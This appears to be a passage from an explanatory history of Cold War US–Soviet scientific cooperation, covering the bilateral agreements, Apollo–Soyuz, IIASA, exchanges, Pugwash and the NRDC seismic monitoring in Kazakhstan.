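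Neither agreement came with a budget. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reviewed the first year and a half and found that American agencies were paying for the work with money meant for other things. The Soviet government was short of hard currency and wanted each host country to pay its visitors' expenses. Some American agencies had no clear legal authority to pay visitors' expenses, and five of 14 project chairmen thought the dispute could harm their projects. Translation cost about $10 a page. One working group on marine pollution could not afford to translate the technical papers the Soviets had sent, so its chairman did not know whether they were any good.

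Progress was slow. In May 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information on water projects, but it did not have a translated reply until the end of September. GAO concluded that the information exchanged so far had brought the United States little technical benefit. American officials had expected the environmental work to take at least five years to bring large returns. A later evaluation of the science and technology agreement, by Catherine Ailes and Arthur Pardee, did not settle how beneficial the cooperation was either. In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of their book, Carey found that the judgment still depended on whether one emphasized what the cooperation had achieved or what it had not.

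### Apollo and Soyuz

The space agreement had one highly public project, the docking of an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz 225 km above the Earth on 17 July 1975. For two days the three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited each other on live television. The official purpose was safety, since compatible docking systems might allow one country to rescue the other's crew.

The engineers arranged the work so that neither side had to learn much about the other's spacecraft. They agreed on a single set of specifications for the parts that would meet, and each country built its own docking system to fit. Apollo crews breathed nearly pure oxygen at low pressure, while Soyuz crews breathed something close to ordinary air, so the Americans built a docking module about 10 feet long as an airlock. The Soviets also changed the atmosphere in Soyuz to make it easier for crews to move between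 the two spacecraft.

Even so, the Soviet Union had to disclose things it had kept secret. Three cosmonauts had died while returning to Earth in 1971, and NASA could not get the details. Once the joint project was under way, the Soviets released information about the accident, and they announced the flight in advance for the first time. The Americans had less to reveal because NASA already did most of its work in public, but they had technology that the Soviets wanted. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA was reporting in 1972 on Soviet interest in NASA's space suits.

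The project cost NASA $214.2 million, plus leftover Apollo hardware worth $100 million, according to *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress. The Soviet government never published its own costs. Critics called the flight a "250 million dollar handshake" and complained that the United States had paid for the Soviet Union to look like its technological equal. This was partly an argument about relative gains in prestige.

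The docking equipment was not worth the money as a rescue system. GAO pointed out that Apollo had only five 16-minute windows in five days to launch and reach Soyuz. The Soviets needed about ten days to prepare a second launch, and the Space Shuttle, the next American spacecraft, would not normally carry a docking module. The flight had more value as a demonstration that two bureaucracies that distrusted each other could build something together. It ran on schedule while most of the other projects were late. GAO attributed this to a precise goal, enough money, regular telephone calls, and the fact that neither country could finish its part if the other failed. NASA's official history also describes the specialists from the two countries as a real team, though NASA was not a neutral judge.

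### Heart disease, cancer and pollution

Most of the medical projects were cheaper and less visible. The Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, a folder of declassified government reports from 1980 to about 1984, describes dozens of them.

One study compared treatments for advanced heart disease in 1,648 patients, about a third of them in the Soviet Union. American surgeons performed coronary bypass operations, while Soviet doctors treated similar patients with an intensive course of drugs. Because patients in the two countries might have differed in many other ways, the researchers also followed a group in each country that received conventional treatment. If those two groups turned out alike, any difference between the surgical patients and the intensive drug patients would more likely be due to the treatment. Doctors in both countries chose patients by the same criteria and sent their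 data to one centre in Seattle.

In cancer research, each country sent the other drugs to test. Early in 1981 two Soviet specialists joined colleagues at the University of Maryland to design a trial of a new platinum compound, and both countries then began testing it to find the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The compound, now called carboplatin, is a standard chemotherapy drug. The Soviet contribution was probably modest, since the US National Cancer Institute supplied the drug, but Soviet patients gave the researchers more evidence.

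The environmental work had mixed results. By June 1974 American scientists had instruments in the Soviet Union to compare methods of measuring air pollution and predicting earthquakes. The Environmental Protection Agency hoped that the earthquake project would confirm a Soviet technique and save American lives and property, but seismologists still have no reliable way to predict earthquakes. The pollution research lasted longer, and in late 1983 scientists from both countries sailed on a Soviet ship to study pollutants that travel long distances over the Pacific.

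American project chairmen often complained that they had more to teach than to learn. Six of the environmental chairmen GAO interviewed thought the exchange of know-how would favour the Soviets in the end, and five expected both sides to benefit. But several accepted the imbalance, because air and water pollution crosses borders and Americans would gain if the Soviets used what they learned to clean up their own country.

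### Linkage and compartmentalization

Kissinger wanted the agreements to encourage Soviet restraint as well as produce research. He thought that if the Soviet Union came to depend on trade, technology and joint projects, it would have something to lose by behaving aggressively. The Department of State (1974) published his main public defence of détente under a title that paired "the reality of competition" with "the imperative of cooperation". In the memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he says the Soviets would get trade arrangements and technology exchanges in return for restraint.

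His best argument, made in Time, was that without linkage, arms control talks could become a "safety valve" for Soviet expansion. Each time the Soviet Union made an aggressive move, people would say that the new tension made the talks even more important. The same reasoning applies to a joint study of heart disease. If a government promises to continue cooperating whatever its rival does, the rival can invade a neighbour and keep all the benefits of cooperation.

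The first argument for compartmentalization is that a government that stops joint work against a disease exposes its own people as well as its rival's, so a threat to stop is hard to believe and would harm both countries if carried out. Cooperation that took years to build can also collapse in weeks. The Office of Technology Assessment reports the view that quiet contact between working scientists, kept away from superpower politics, might do more to reduce tension in the long run than any grand gesture. Several American medical researchers reasoned similarly in 1980, when they kept working with Soviet colleagues because they thought humanitarian exchanges were most important when relations were bad.

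Neither doctrine was exclusive to one side. In the early 1960s, the United States had tried to keep space cooperation separate from other disputes, while the Soviet government had insisted on settling disarmament first.

The two doctrines suit different kinds of cooperation. Linkage is most likely to work when the rival wants what is offered, such as cheap credit or advanced computers, much more than the government offering it does. It works badly when both sides need the result about equally. Nixon had hoped to create a vested interest on both sides, and to the extent that he succeeded, cutting the agreements would also hurt the United States more.

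### Jackson–Vanik and the dissident trials

Congress soon took linkage further than Kissinger wanted. In December 1974 it passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade status and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The amendment was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews who wanted to leave. Kissinger had tried to link trade to Soviet foreign policy, but Senator Henry Jackson linked it to how the Soviet government treated its own citizens.

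Kissinger claims that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from 400 a year in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and that he had a Soviet promise of 45,000. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the new terms and gave up its 1972 trade agreement with the United States. About 13,000 Jews left that year. The drop is weaker evidence for Kissinger than it seems, because emigration had already fallen to about 20,000 in 1974, before the amendment became law, and it rose to about 51,000 in 1979 with the amendment still in force. Soviet leaders seem to have raised or lowered emigration according to what they hoped to get from Washington. This gives some support to linkage in general but doesn't show that Jackson's version worked.

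The quarrel over trade did not spread to the science agreements. Apollo and Soyuz docked six months after the Soviet Union gave up the trade agreement, and in May 1977 the two governments renewed the space agreement for five years. They also set up working groups to plan a joint flight of the Space Shuttle and a Soviet Salyut space station, which they thought might take place in 1981.

Disputes over human rights began to affect the science agreements in 1978. That July, President Carter cancelled a visit to Moscow by his science adviser, Frank Press, over the trials of the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Aleksandr Ginzburg. The White House was also beginning to doubt that the United States should take part in another spectacular joint flight with the Soviets, and it gradually dropped the Shuttle–Salyut project. Some American scientists started their own boycott. By 1980 several had left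 the medical projects, either because of the political tension or because they could not in good conscience work with a government that persecuted their colleagues.

### Afghanistan, Poland and a Korean airliner

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration kept the agreements in force but cut their funding and banned high-level meetings. It suspended all work under the agriculture agreement. The Department of Energy postponed eleven areas of cooperation indefinitely and kept one. In the first half of 1980, space exchanges were at about 30% of their level a year earlier. The US National Academy of Sciences separately suspended its meetings with the Soviet academy.

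Reagan instead ended agreements by not renewing them when their fixed terms expired. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, he announced that the space agreement would lapse in May 1982, the energy agreement in June, and the science and technology agreement in July. The administration also withdrew from IIASA, an East–West research institute near Vienna.

The health and environment agreements came up for renewal in the same week as the space agreement, and the administration extended both to 1987. The expiry dates therefore don't explain which agreements survived. Officials told Congress that they were continuing activities of particular benefit to the United States, especially in health, environmental protection and safety. In practice the administration partly compartmentalized cooperation, giving up the most visible projects and protecting some of the work on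 shared dangers.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan responded by ending talks on renewing the transport agreement. This was an odd choice, because it stopped joint work on making air travel safer. All the exchanges under the agreement in 1981 and 1982 had concerned civil aviation. American and Soviet experts had been working on a common radar signal for identifying aircraft, and Soviet airliners had carried American equipment to record how well a navigation system worked near the Soviet Union's polar borders.

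By early 1984, activity under the seven remaining agreements had fallen to less than 20% of the 1979 level. State Department officials warned that this average was misleading, because the cuts were so uneven. Their figures compare American participation in exchanges in 1982 with 1979, although they leave out space and housing:

| Agreement | 1982 participation as % of 1979 | What happened to the agreement |
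|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75 | Renewed in 1983 |
| Health and artificial heart | 54 | Extended to 1987 |
| Transport | 50 | Renewal talks ended in 1983 |
| Environment | 45 | Extended to 1987 |
| Agriculture | 21 | Remained in force |
| Science and technology | 11 | Lapsed in July 1982 |
| Oceans | 5 | Extended to December 1984 |
| Energy | 0 | Lapsed in June 1982 |

Renewal did not guarantee that an agreement would stay active. The oceans agreement was still in force, but activity under it had shrunk almost to nothing. The ban on high-level contacts caused much of this decline. It kept the administration from appointing an American co-chairman for the environmental committee, so the Environmental Protection Agency struggled to arrange even routine business. Old projects were ending, and nobody had the authority to start new ones. Officials wrote about five of the agreements that "we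 have retained the cooperative structure while watching them atrophy".

Some projects survived because they ran outside the agreements. Under a four-country agreement in 1980, the Soviet Union added compatible satellites to a system that the United States, Canada and France were developing to find crashed aircraft and sinking ships. The work continued when the space agreement lapsed, and in September 1982 a Soviet satellite helped rescuers find a light aircraft that had crashed in Canada. In the mid-1980s, three American instruments flew on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet under arrangements with third parties. One of them, a University of Chicago dust counter, was part of a West German package. The WHO had similarly acted as a third party in the work on smallpox.

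### Did the agreements leak technology?

Another reason conservatives wanted cuts was that they thought the Soviet Union was using scientific exchanges to collect technology for its weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* argues that the Soviets sent the United States some ballet troupes and art exhibitions but mostly scientists, who went to American research centres to learn about technology with military uses. The Soviet government certainly wanted such technology. The Office of Technology Assessment had no doubt that it was running an aggressive campaign to acquire Western know-how, particularly about space.

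The government's own assessment of the eleven agreements was less alarming. In 1983 officials told Congress that intelligence agencies routinely reviewed the projects and rarely found a risk of passing on militarily important technology, because most of the work was basic research or concerned health, safety or the environment. When they did find a risk, officials cancelled or changed the project. The departments running the projects had a reason to play down the danger, but the intelligence agencies that reviewed them had much less.

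The United States also slowed work on computers, the most sensitive field in the early years, to avoid a one-way transfer. The US National Bureau of Standards saw "some conceivable risk" in two proposed projects on measuring antennas and radio waves. It judged the risk small enough to accept, but work on the projects had not begun by the end of 1982.

The Soviets could get around controls on official exchanges by going through private companies. American officials once turned down a Soviet request to visit the Grand Coulee Dam because the Soviets had refused three times to let Americans see a comparable dam. The Soviets then approached an American company that had supplied equipment for the dam and wanted their business, and they got a two-day tour and some technical information. The American government lost its bargaining power as a result.

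In hindsight, the most worrying project was probably one on making substances with microbes. At a meeting in Moscow in June 1973, the Americans proposed a formal exchange of the names and locations of institutes, the people working there and the goals of their work. The Soviets replied that this information was already available and that a formal exchange was unnecessary. The American chairman doubted afterwards that they wanted a full and open exchange. Within a few years, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. GAO's account doesn't suggest that anyone connected the project with weapons work at the time, and no evidence has shown that it helped Biopreparat. But the project could have given Soviet scientists useful knowledge of industrial fermentation while telling the Americans very little about what the Soviet institutes did.

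Americans also learned from the Soviets. One American participant learned enough from a joint project on polymer concretes to win a contract for building bases for the MX, a new American nuclear missile. The charge that cooperation leaked knowledge to the Soviets is much stronger against commercial contacts and some academic exchanges than against the health and environment agreements. The administration's choice of what to renew in 1982 suggests that it thought so too.

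### What the cuts achieved and cost

As far as anyone can tell, the cuts did not end any of the Soviet actions that provoked them. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until February 1989. The Polish government formally lifted martial law in July 1983, after crushing most open resistance. The Soviet government did not apologise for shooting down the airliner.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cuts came together with a grain embargo, the Olympic boycott and other measures, so nobody can isolate their effect. The cuts were also small next to what Soviet leaders thought was at stake in Afghanistan. A penalty that cannot reverse an invasion may still help to discourage the next one, though historians can't easily observe that effect. Defenders of linkage could say that the United States had never tested it with large enough benefits.

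Cooperation did not restrain the Soviet Union either. Activity under the agreements was at or near its peak in 1979, the year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that space cooperation had far-reaching effects on foreign policy. French leaders had started working with the Soviets in space for political reasons, but they came to value the scientific and economic benefits more and did not interrupt the work over political events. In June 1982, a month after the American space agreement lapsed, a French astronaut flew to a Soviet space station. Continuing to cooperate seems to have given France no more influence on Soviet policy than sanctions gave the United States, but France still benefited from the research.

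The harm to the United States is easier to see. The Department of Energy had built a $10 million component for a Soviet pilot plant that generated electricity by passing hot gas through a magnetic field. No plant in the West could test it under similar conditions. This was the only energy project the department wanted to keep in 1980, but officials stopped the delivery because it would have been too visible. The department then did not know what to do with the equipment. Officials could not tell how much the Soviet programme had suffered, partly because no American team had spent time in Moscow to find out.

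Space cooperation was also a poor choice for a sanction. The Soviet Union landed two probes on Venus in March 1982, when the United States had no plans to send a spacecraft there before 1988. It also had medical data from flights far longer than any the Shuttle could make. American officials later described the space agreement as one of the few that had clearly benefited the United States more than the Soviet Union. An Antarctic voyage by 13 American scientists on a Soviet ship saved the US ocean agency about $1.25 million in the 1982 fiscal year, but by 1983 the oceans agreement supported only a few routine visits. The ban on high-level meetings also reduced American knowledge of Soviet harvests, because the Soviets would not let the embassy's agricultural attaché travel to inspect crops until senior officials met.

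In a speech on 27 June 1984, Reagan argued that a protest can be worth making even if it changes nothing (Reagan Library, 1984). He said the United States needed ways short of military threats to show that Soviet actions mattered. But he also admitted that cutting contacts hurt Soviet citizens who were not responsible for their government's conduct, and called this a dilemma. His argument is a reasonable defence of sanctions as a moral statement, but a weaker defence of these particular ones, because the administration could have chosen measures that hurt the Soviet government more and American researchers less.

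In the same speech, Reagan announced steps to revive the environment, housing, health and agriculture agreements. He said activity had declined because the joint committees had not met, but he did not mention that his own government had kept senior officials away. Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, so the administration was giving up part of its sanction without getting what it had asked for. It did this because it now wanted a better working relationship with Moscow. The American agencies involved were also eager to resume their projects. In October 1984 Reagan signed a congressional resolution supporting renewed cooperation in space, and the two governments signed a new space agreement in April 1987.

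The environmental agreement of May 1972 outlasted the Soviet Union. In June 1994 the United States and Russia signed a successor, which refers to the experience gained under the 1972 agreement (University of Oregon treaty collection, 1994).

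## IIASA and the exchange of scientists

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a research institute in Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its formal members are academies of science and similar organisations rather than governments, but the Reagan administration withdrew from it in 1982. American and Soviet scientists also met through exchange programmes and private conferences and, in 1986, at an American campaign group's seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Governments paid for some of these contacts and only tolerated others. The contacts were harder for governments to end than an official agreement, but it is also harder to tell what they achieved.

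### From Johnson's idea to a charter

In 1966 President Johnson was looking for ways of "bridge-building" with the Soviet bloc. A group of officials suggested an East–West university that would teach Eastern Europeans Western farming and management methods. Johnson liked the idea, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, feared it would undercut the American policy of not recognising East Germany. In December Johnson gave the project to McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then president of the Ford Foundation. McDonald (1998), who worked at IIASA, reconstructs the negotiations in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, mainly from American documents.

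Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and the son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin. They discussed problems that every industrial country had, such as managing hospitals, underground railways and air traffic. In the report on his first trip, in 1967, Bundy argued for the research on its merits and did not mention bridge-building. The proposed method was systems analysis, which treats a complicated problem as a set of interacting parts and usually describes them in a mathematical model. Americans led the field, and the Soviets wanted to learn it.

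The status of East Germany nearly ended the project. In June 1968 experts met at the University of Sussex to plan the institute, but the Soviets, Poles and East Germans cancelled because of a crisis over Berlin. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August, but by October Gvishiani was in Rome discussing the institute. The negotiators avoided the question of East Germany's status by making the institute non-governmental, so that academies would sign the charter and no government would have to recognise another. Raiffa, the Harvard decision theorist who advised Bundy and became the first director, later called this a lucky solution, though he admitted that nobody was very clear what "non-governmental" meant, since governments were going to pay.

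Some of the main decisions came during a walk in the woods near Moscow in the summer of 1969. The institute's governing council would have a Soviet chairman, and its director would be an American. Gvishiani himself proposed English as the only working language.

Choosing a site took three more years. The Soviets preferred Vienna, while the Americans thought London or Paris would attract better researchers. France offered the former headquarters of NATO's military command at Fontainebleau, but it could exempt the institute from tax only under a treaty, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one that involved East Germany. Austria could offer tax exemption without a treaty. The institute's name also caused trouble, and Raiffa says he suggested "applied systems analysis" because nobody would know what it meant.

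Twelve organisations founded the institute in London in October 1972. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Canada, Japan, East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

### The rules that protected it

The charter gave each bloc an effective veto. Raiffa could recall only one real vote, on the site, because the council discussed everything else until all its members agreed. The superpowers paid equal shares of the budget. The other members also paid equal shares, so Bulgaria contributed as much as Japan.

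Hiring was the hardest issue. Western members wanted the director to choose every researcher, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted national quotas and a strong say in which of their citizens were hired. After about six months of argument, the Soviet academy agreed to submit lists of nominees, and Raiffa, the director, could ask for more names if he found nobody suitable. By the time he left in 1975, he could recruit Soviet scientists who were not on a list. Researchers had fixed-term contracts, partly because Raiffa could not tell in advance which Eastern candidates would do well.

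IIASA did no secret research, so there was little for a spy to steal. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. When colleagues suspected someone of working for an intelligence agency, he usually did not pursue the matter, which alarmed American officials. He also discouraged Eastern researchers who asked him about defecting, because a defection might have closed the institute.

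The founders agreed early to avoid military questions, and at first the council was wary of anything political. In 1974 it rejected a summer workshop on the economics of deep-sea mining because governments were then negotiating the law of the sea. Gvishiani also asked Raiffa to avoid population, which Soviet doctrine treated as a capitalist problem. Three years later Soviet reviewers complained that the programme had nothing on population, and the two men added the subject to a project on food. The limits later loosened. According to IIASA, its researchers in the 1980s studied how much more food the world could produce if governments moved military spending into agriculture.

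### A model both sides could argue over

In 1981 James Vaupel, an American demographer, met Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, at IIASA. They had come to work on different projects but began to study populations whose members differ in their risk of dying. They wrote at least 13 papers together there.

The basic idea needs only two groups. Suppose a population starts with 1,000 robust people, who each have a 1% chance of dying in any year, and 1,000 frail people, who each have a 10% chance. If $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the numbers still alive in each group, the death rate of the whole population is

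$$m = \frac{0.01N_r + 0.10N_f}{N_r + N_f}$$

The overall death rate is 5.5% in the first year. After ten years, about 904 robust people and 349 frail people are alive, and the rate has fallen to 3.5%. After 20 years it is about 2.2%. The rate falls even though nobody becomes healthier, because the frail people die sooner and robust people make up more of those who are left.

A health ministry in either bloc might have taken such a fall as proof of good medical care. A Soviet and an American researcher who disagreed about the cause could each enter their own estimates into the model, for how many people were frail and how much more likely those people were to die, and see whose estimates fitted the records. They would still disagree, but about estimates they could check rather than whose medical system was better.

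A model's equations could also contain hidden political assumptions. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, wanted IIASA to build models of the whole world's future like the one behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 bestseller that predicted economic collapse if growth continued. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, despised this work and threatened to withdraw Britain's Royal Society from the institute. In the end IIASA held conferences at which modellers from around the world had to document their work so that critics could examine it. Both men were Westerners, so the institute's divisions did not always follow the blocs. IIASA's most influential model was probably its acid rain model, which European governments later used in negotiations.

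### How Washington left and came back

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation's international division, and the foundation stopped paying for IIASA. It cited other priorities, too little Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money, but the administration took it out again and added national security to the reasons. In March 1982 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, also cited martial law in Poland. With so many stated reasons, it is hard to say which was decisive.

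The year before, a British magazine had alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in espionage over North Sea oil. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and went home. McDonald found that people still disagreed in the 1990s about the secret American evidence of Soviet misuse. Some said it fully justified leaving, and others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence. He guesses that most of the Soviet and Eastern European agents were there to watch their own countrymen.

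Because IIASA's members were not governments, the United States could keep its seat. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, replaced it the next day. The American Academy raised $1.15 million for 1983, or 57% of what it owed. The Soviet academy paid $1.92 million. The Soviet Union had also decided at a high level to withdraw, but Gvishiani persuaded his superior that it should stay, and his superior then won over Yuri Andropov, the longtime head of the KGB. Britain's Royal Society left, and nobody could find the money for a replacement.

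From 1984 the administration allowed support for individual projects after a security review. The American Academy submitted its first large proposal, for $500,000, in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected it in March 1987. Later applications succeeded, but each took more than a year. By 1989 the academy was so frustrated that it threatened to give up the seat.

Climate change helped bring the US government back to IIASA. At a conference in the Netherlands in November 1989, the United States refused to support targets for cutting greenhouse gases, arguing that too little was known about how to meet them or what they would cost. President George H. W. Bush told his science adviser, Allan Bromley, to create something that would supply this information. IIASA already had the researchers, and on 28 December Bromley telephoned to say that Bush wanted to take part. By then the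 Berlin Wall had fallen. One official recalled that "fifty folks" from the Defense Department used to come to meetings to argue against the institute, but they had stopped coming. A non-governmental charter had preserved the American seat for seven years, but full government support returned only as the Cold War was ending.

### Members since the invasion of Ukraine

IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 member organisations at the end of 2025, including those of the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Income from members, part of a budget of about €33 million, fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and staff accepted temporary cost-saving measures. The United States has provided a five-year grant, and China is doubling its contribution from 2026.

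After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western institutions cut their ties with Russian science. ALLEA, the European federation of academies, suspended the Russian and Belarusian academies. IIASA kept the Russian Academy of Sciences as a member alongside Ukraine's. Its then director general, Albert van Jaarsveld, signed a letter to *Nature* arguing that joint work with any military use should stop but that cutting every tie would harm research on climate, food and health. IIASA's *Pleas for peace* quotes the letter's warning that an institution that loses its standing as a neutral broker cannot get it back.

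Both academies still have seats on the council, Russians are among the largest national groups on the staff, and IIASA researchers still publish with Russian colleagues on subjects such as peat fires. The institute ranks political and financial decisions made outside it as its greatest risk. Another drawback of keeping the Russian academy is that it gives a state academy the standing of an ordinary member while its government is invading another member's country. IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026) announces a larger role in diplomacy, but so far the institute can show more research than diplomatic results from this period.

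### Exchanges by quota

IIASA let scientists from the two blocs work in the same building for years, which was unusual because most contacts were visits. On 27 January 1958, William Lacy, an adviser to President Eisenhower, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, signed the first general exchange agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It covered films, exhibitions, athletes and farming delegations as well as students and scientists. In July 1959, the two countries' national academies of sciences added their own programme, under which researchers visited for weeks or months.

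The governments negotiated in advance how many people each side would send, and each generally sent about as many as it received, but access was unequal. American scientists applied to their academy, while Soviet scientists needed approval from an institute, the Communist Party and the security services. Some of the best Soviet researchers could never travel because they were Jewish, had done secret work or had displeased an official. Americans in the Soviet Union often found archives and whole cities closed to them. The US government in turn closed parts of the country to Soviet visitors and kept them out of sensitive laboratories.

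The first Soviet students to arrive in 1958 included Oleg Kalugin and Aleksandr Yakovlev, who both studied at Columbia University in New York. Kalugin was a KGB officer who later became a general. Yakovlev had been sent abroad by a screening system meant to select loyal people, but in the 1980s he became the main architect of *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness. He was quite critical of the United States for years after his return, so his stay at Columbia can explain only part of his later views.

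### Pugwash and Track II

In July 1957, before any government agreement, 22 scientists from both blocs and several other countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in response to a manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had signed in 1955. The Pugwash conferences became regular, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

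Pugwash was an early example of Track II, unofficial talks between experts from rival states who have no authority to commit their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term in 1981. Participants can suggest ideas their governments have not approved. Experts from the other side then look for flaws, and the participants tell officials at home what they heard. If an idea fails, no government loses face, because none proposed it.

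The method needs people who are close enough to their governments to be heard but independent enough to say something new. Soviet participants usually had the access but much less independence. Official and unofficial talks were also sometimes hard to tell apart. When four of IIASA's negotiators met in London in December 1970, they described the meeting as completely unofficial, and then each confirmed that he had authority to negotiate for his government.

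In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to help monitor a ban on nuclear tests. That December, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he could accept three on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. The scientists had suggested a useful device, but they could not settle how many foreign inspections a government should allow.

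### The protest over Sakharov

In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov was a foreign member of the US National Academy of Sciences, which suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet academy the following month. The US academy let exchanges of individual scientists continue, though many Americans refused to take part.

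Philip Handler, the academy's president, had taken over from Bundy as the chief American negotiator for IIASA. In 1981 he protested to the White House and Congress when the administration stopped funding the institute, even though the academy's seminars with the Soviets were still suspended. The two positions can be reconciled, because a joint seminar honoured the Soviet academy, which had failed to defend Sakharov, whereas leaving IIASA would also have hurt the other members.

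In 1980 Handler's academy also set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, whose members included physicists who had long advised on weapons. From 1981 the committee met privately with a matching group from the Soviet academy, usually twice a year, which reopened regular contact between the academies. The Americans were compartmentalizing, because they thought the risk of nuclear war was too serious to stop discussing. An opponent could reasonably have answered that this preserved the contact the Soviet leadership would have missed most. The academies signed a new exchange agreement in 1986, and Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow that December.

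### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites, which were near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 km from the Soviet site, and two more stations followed.

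An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. To verify a treaty, seismologists have to detect the signal above the natural background noise, tell it from an earthquake and estimate the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union was not testing in 1986, so the team measured the background noise and how strongly waves from earthquakes and other sources travelled through the rock. The area was very quiet, and high-frequency waves in particular travelled well.

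This was relevant to an American accusation. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. Seismologists later settled on roughly this relation for the Soviet site, where $m_b$ is the magnitude of the signal and $Y$ is the explosive yield in kilotons:

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y$$

An explosion of a given yield has a magnitude about 0.4 lower in Nevada than in Kazakhstan, because the hotter rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the energy. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give a yield of about 510 kilotons. American agencies corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. The Kazakhstan measurements supported those who wanted a large correction, as earlier research had. In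 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

The measurements were also relevant to detecting hidden tests. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which may weaken the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 70. A 1-kiloton test would then look like an explosion of about 14 tons. In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons in Kazakhstan, and the stations recorded them. Muffling works less well at high frequencies, so a test is harder to hide in a region where high-frequency waves travel far.

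The project did not prove that seismologists could detect and identify every test. A chemical explosion in solid rock only roughly approximates a nuclear one in a cavity, and identifying a small signal is harder than recording it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that if a government tried hard to conceal explosions below 1 or 2 kilotons, monitors could fail to identify them with confidence. The Soviet military also had the stations switched off during Soviet tests, which resumed in February 1987.

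The political result was clearer. American officials had long assumed that the Soviet Union would never let foreigners run instruments so close to a secret test site, but a private group got permission within weeks. In 1988 the two governments went much further in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. They ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990, after adding detailed rules for verification.

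### How much influence did the scientists have?

The strongest claims concern arms control. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, argues that a small group of American strategists worked out the idea of arms control around 1960, persuaded the Kennedy administration, and passed it to Soviet scientists through meetings such as Pugwash. One of the strategists' ideas was that missile defences are dangerous, because each side will build more missiles to get through the other's. When American officials put this to Kosygin in June 1967, he found it absurd to object to defence. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

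Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet sources to trace similar contacts. He argues that scientists had difficulty reaching a centralised government, but that a few with access to the leader could change policy quickly. His best example is Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev and arranged the NRDC stations from the Soviet side. Having American seismologists in Kazakhstan gave Velikhov an argument for continuing the pause in testing, and Gorbachev extended it in August 1986.

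Both accounts compete with simpler explanations. By 1972 the Soviet missile defences around Moscow were expensive and unimpressive, and the Americans had better technology, so the Soviet government had good reason to limit defences regardless of what its scientists had heard at Pugwash. Gorbachev already wanted to stop testing when the NRDC arrived. The scientists probably influenced how the governments cooperated more than whether they wanted to cooperate. That was still valuable, since a leader who wants a test ban needs to know whether seismic stations will work.

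The claims about IIASA are broader and harder to test. Rindzevičiūtė (2016), in *The Power of Systems*, calls the institute a rare zone of freedom where leading Soviet scientists could read Western literature and try out new ideas. At an IIASA conference in 1983, for example, Soviet scholars publicly discussed the economist Nikolai Kondratieff, whose theories Stalin had condemned. In a later article, Rindzevičiūtė argues that systems analysis helped to liberalise the Soviet regime from within.

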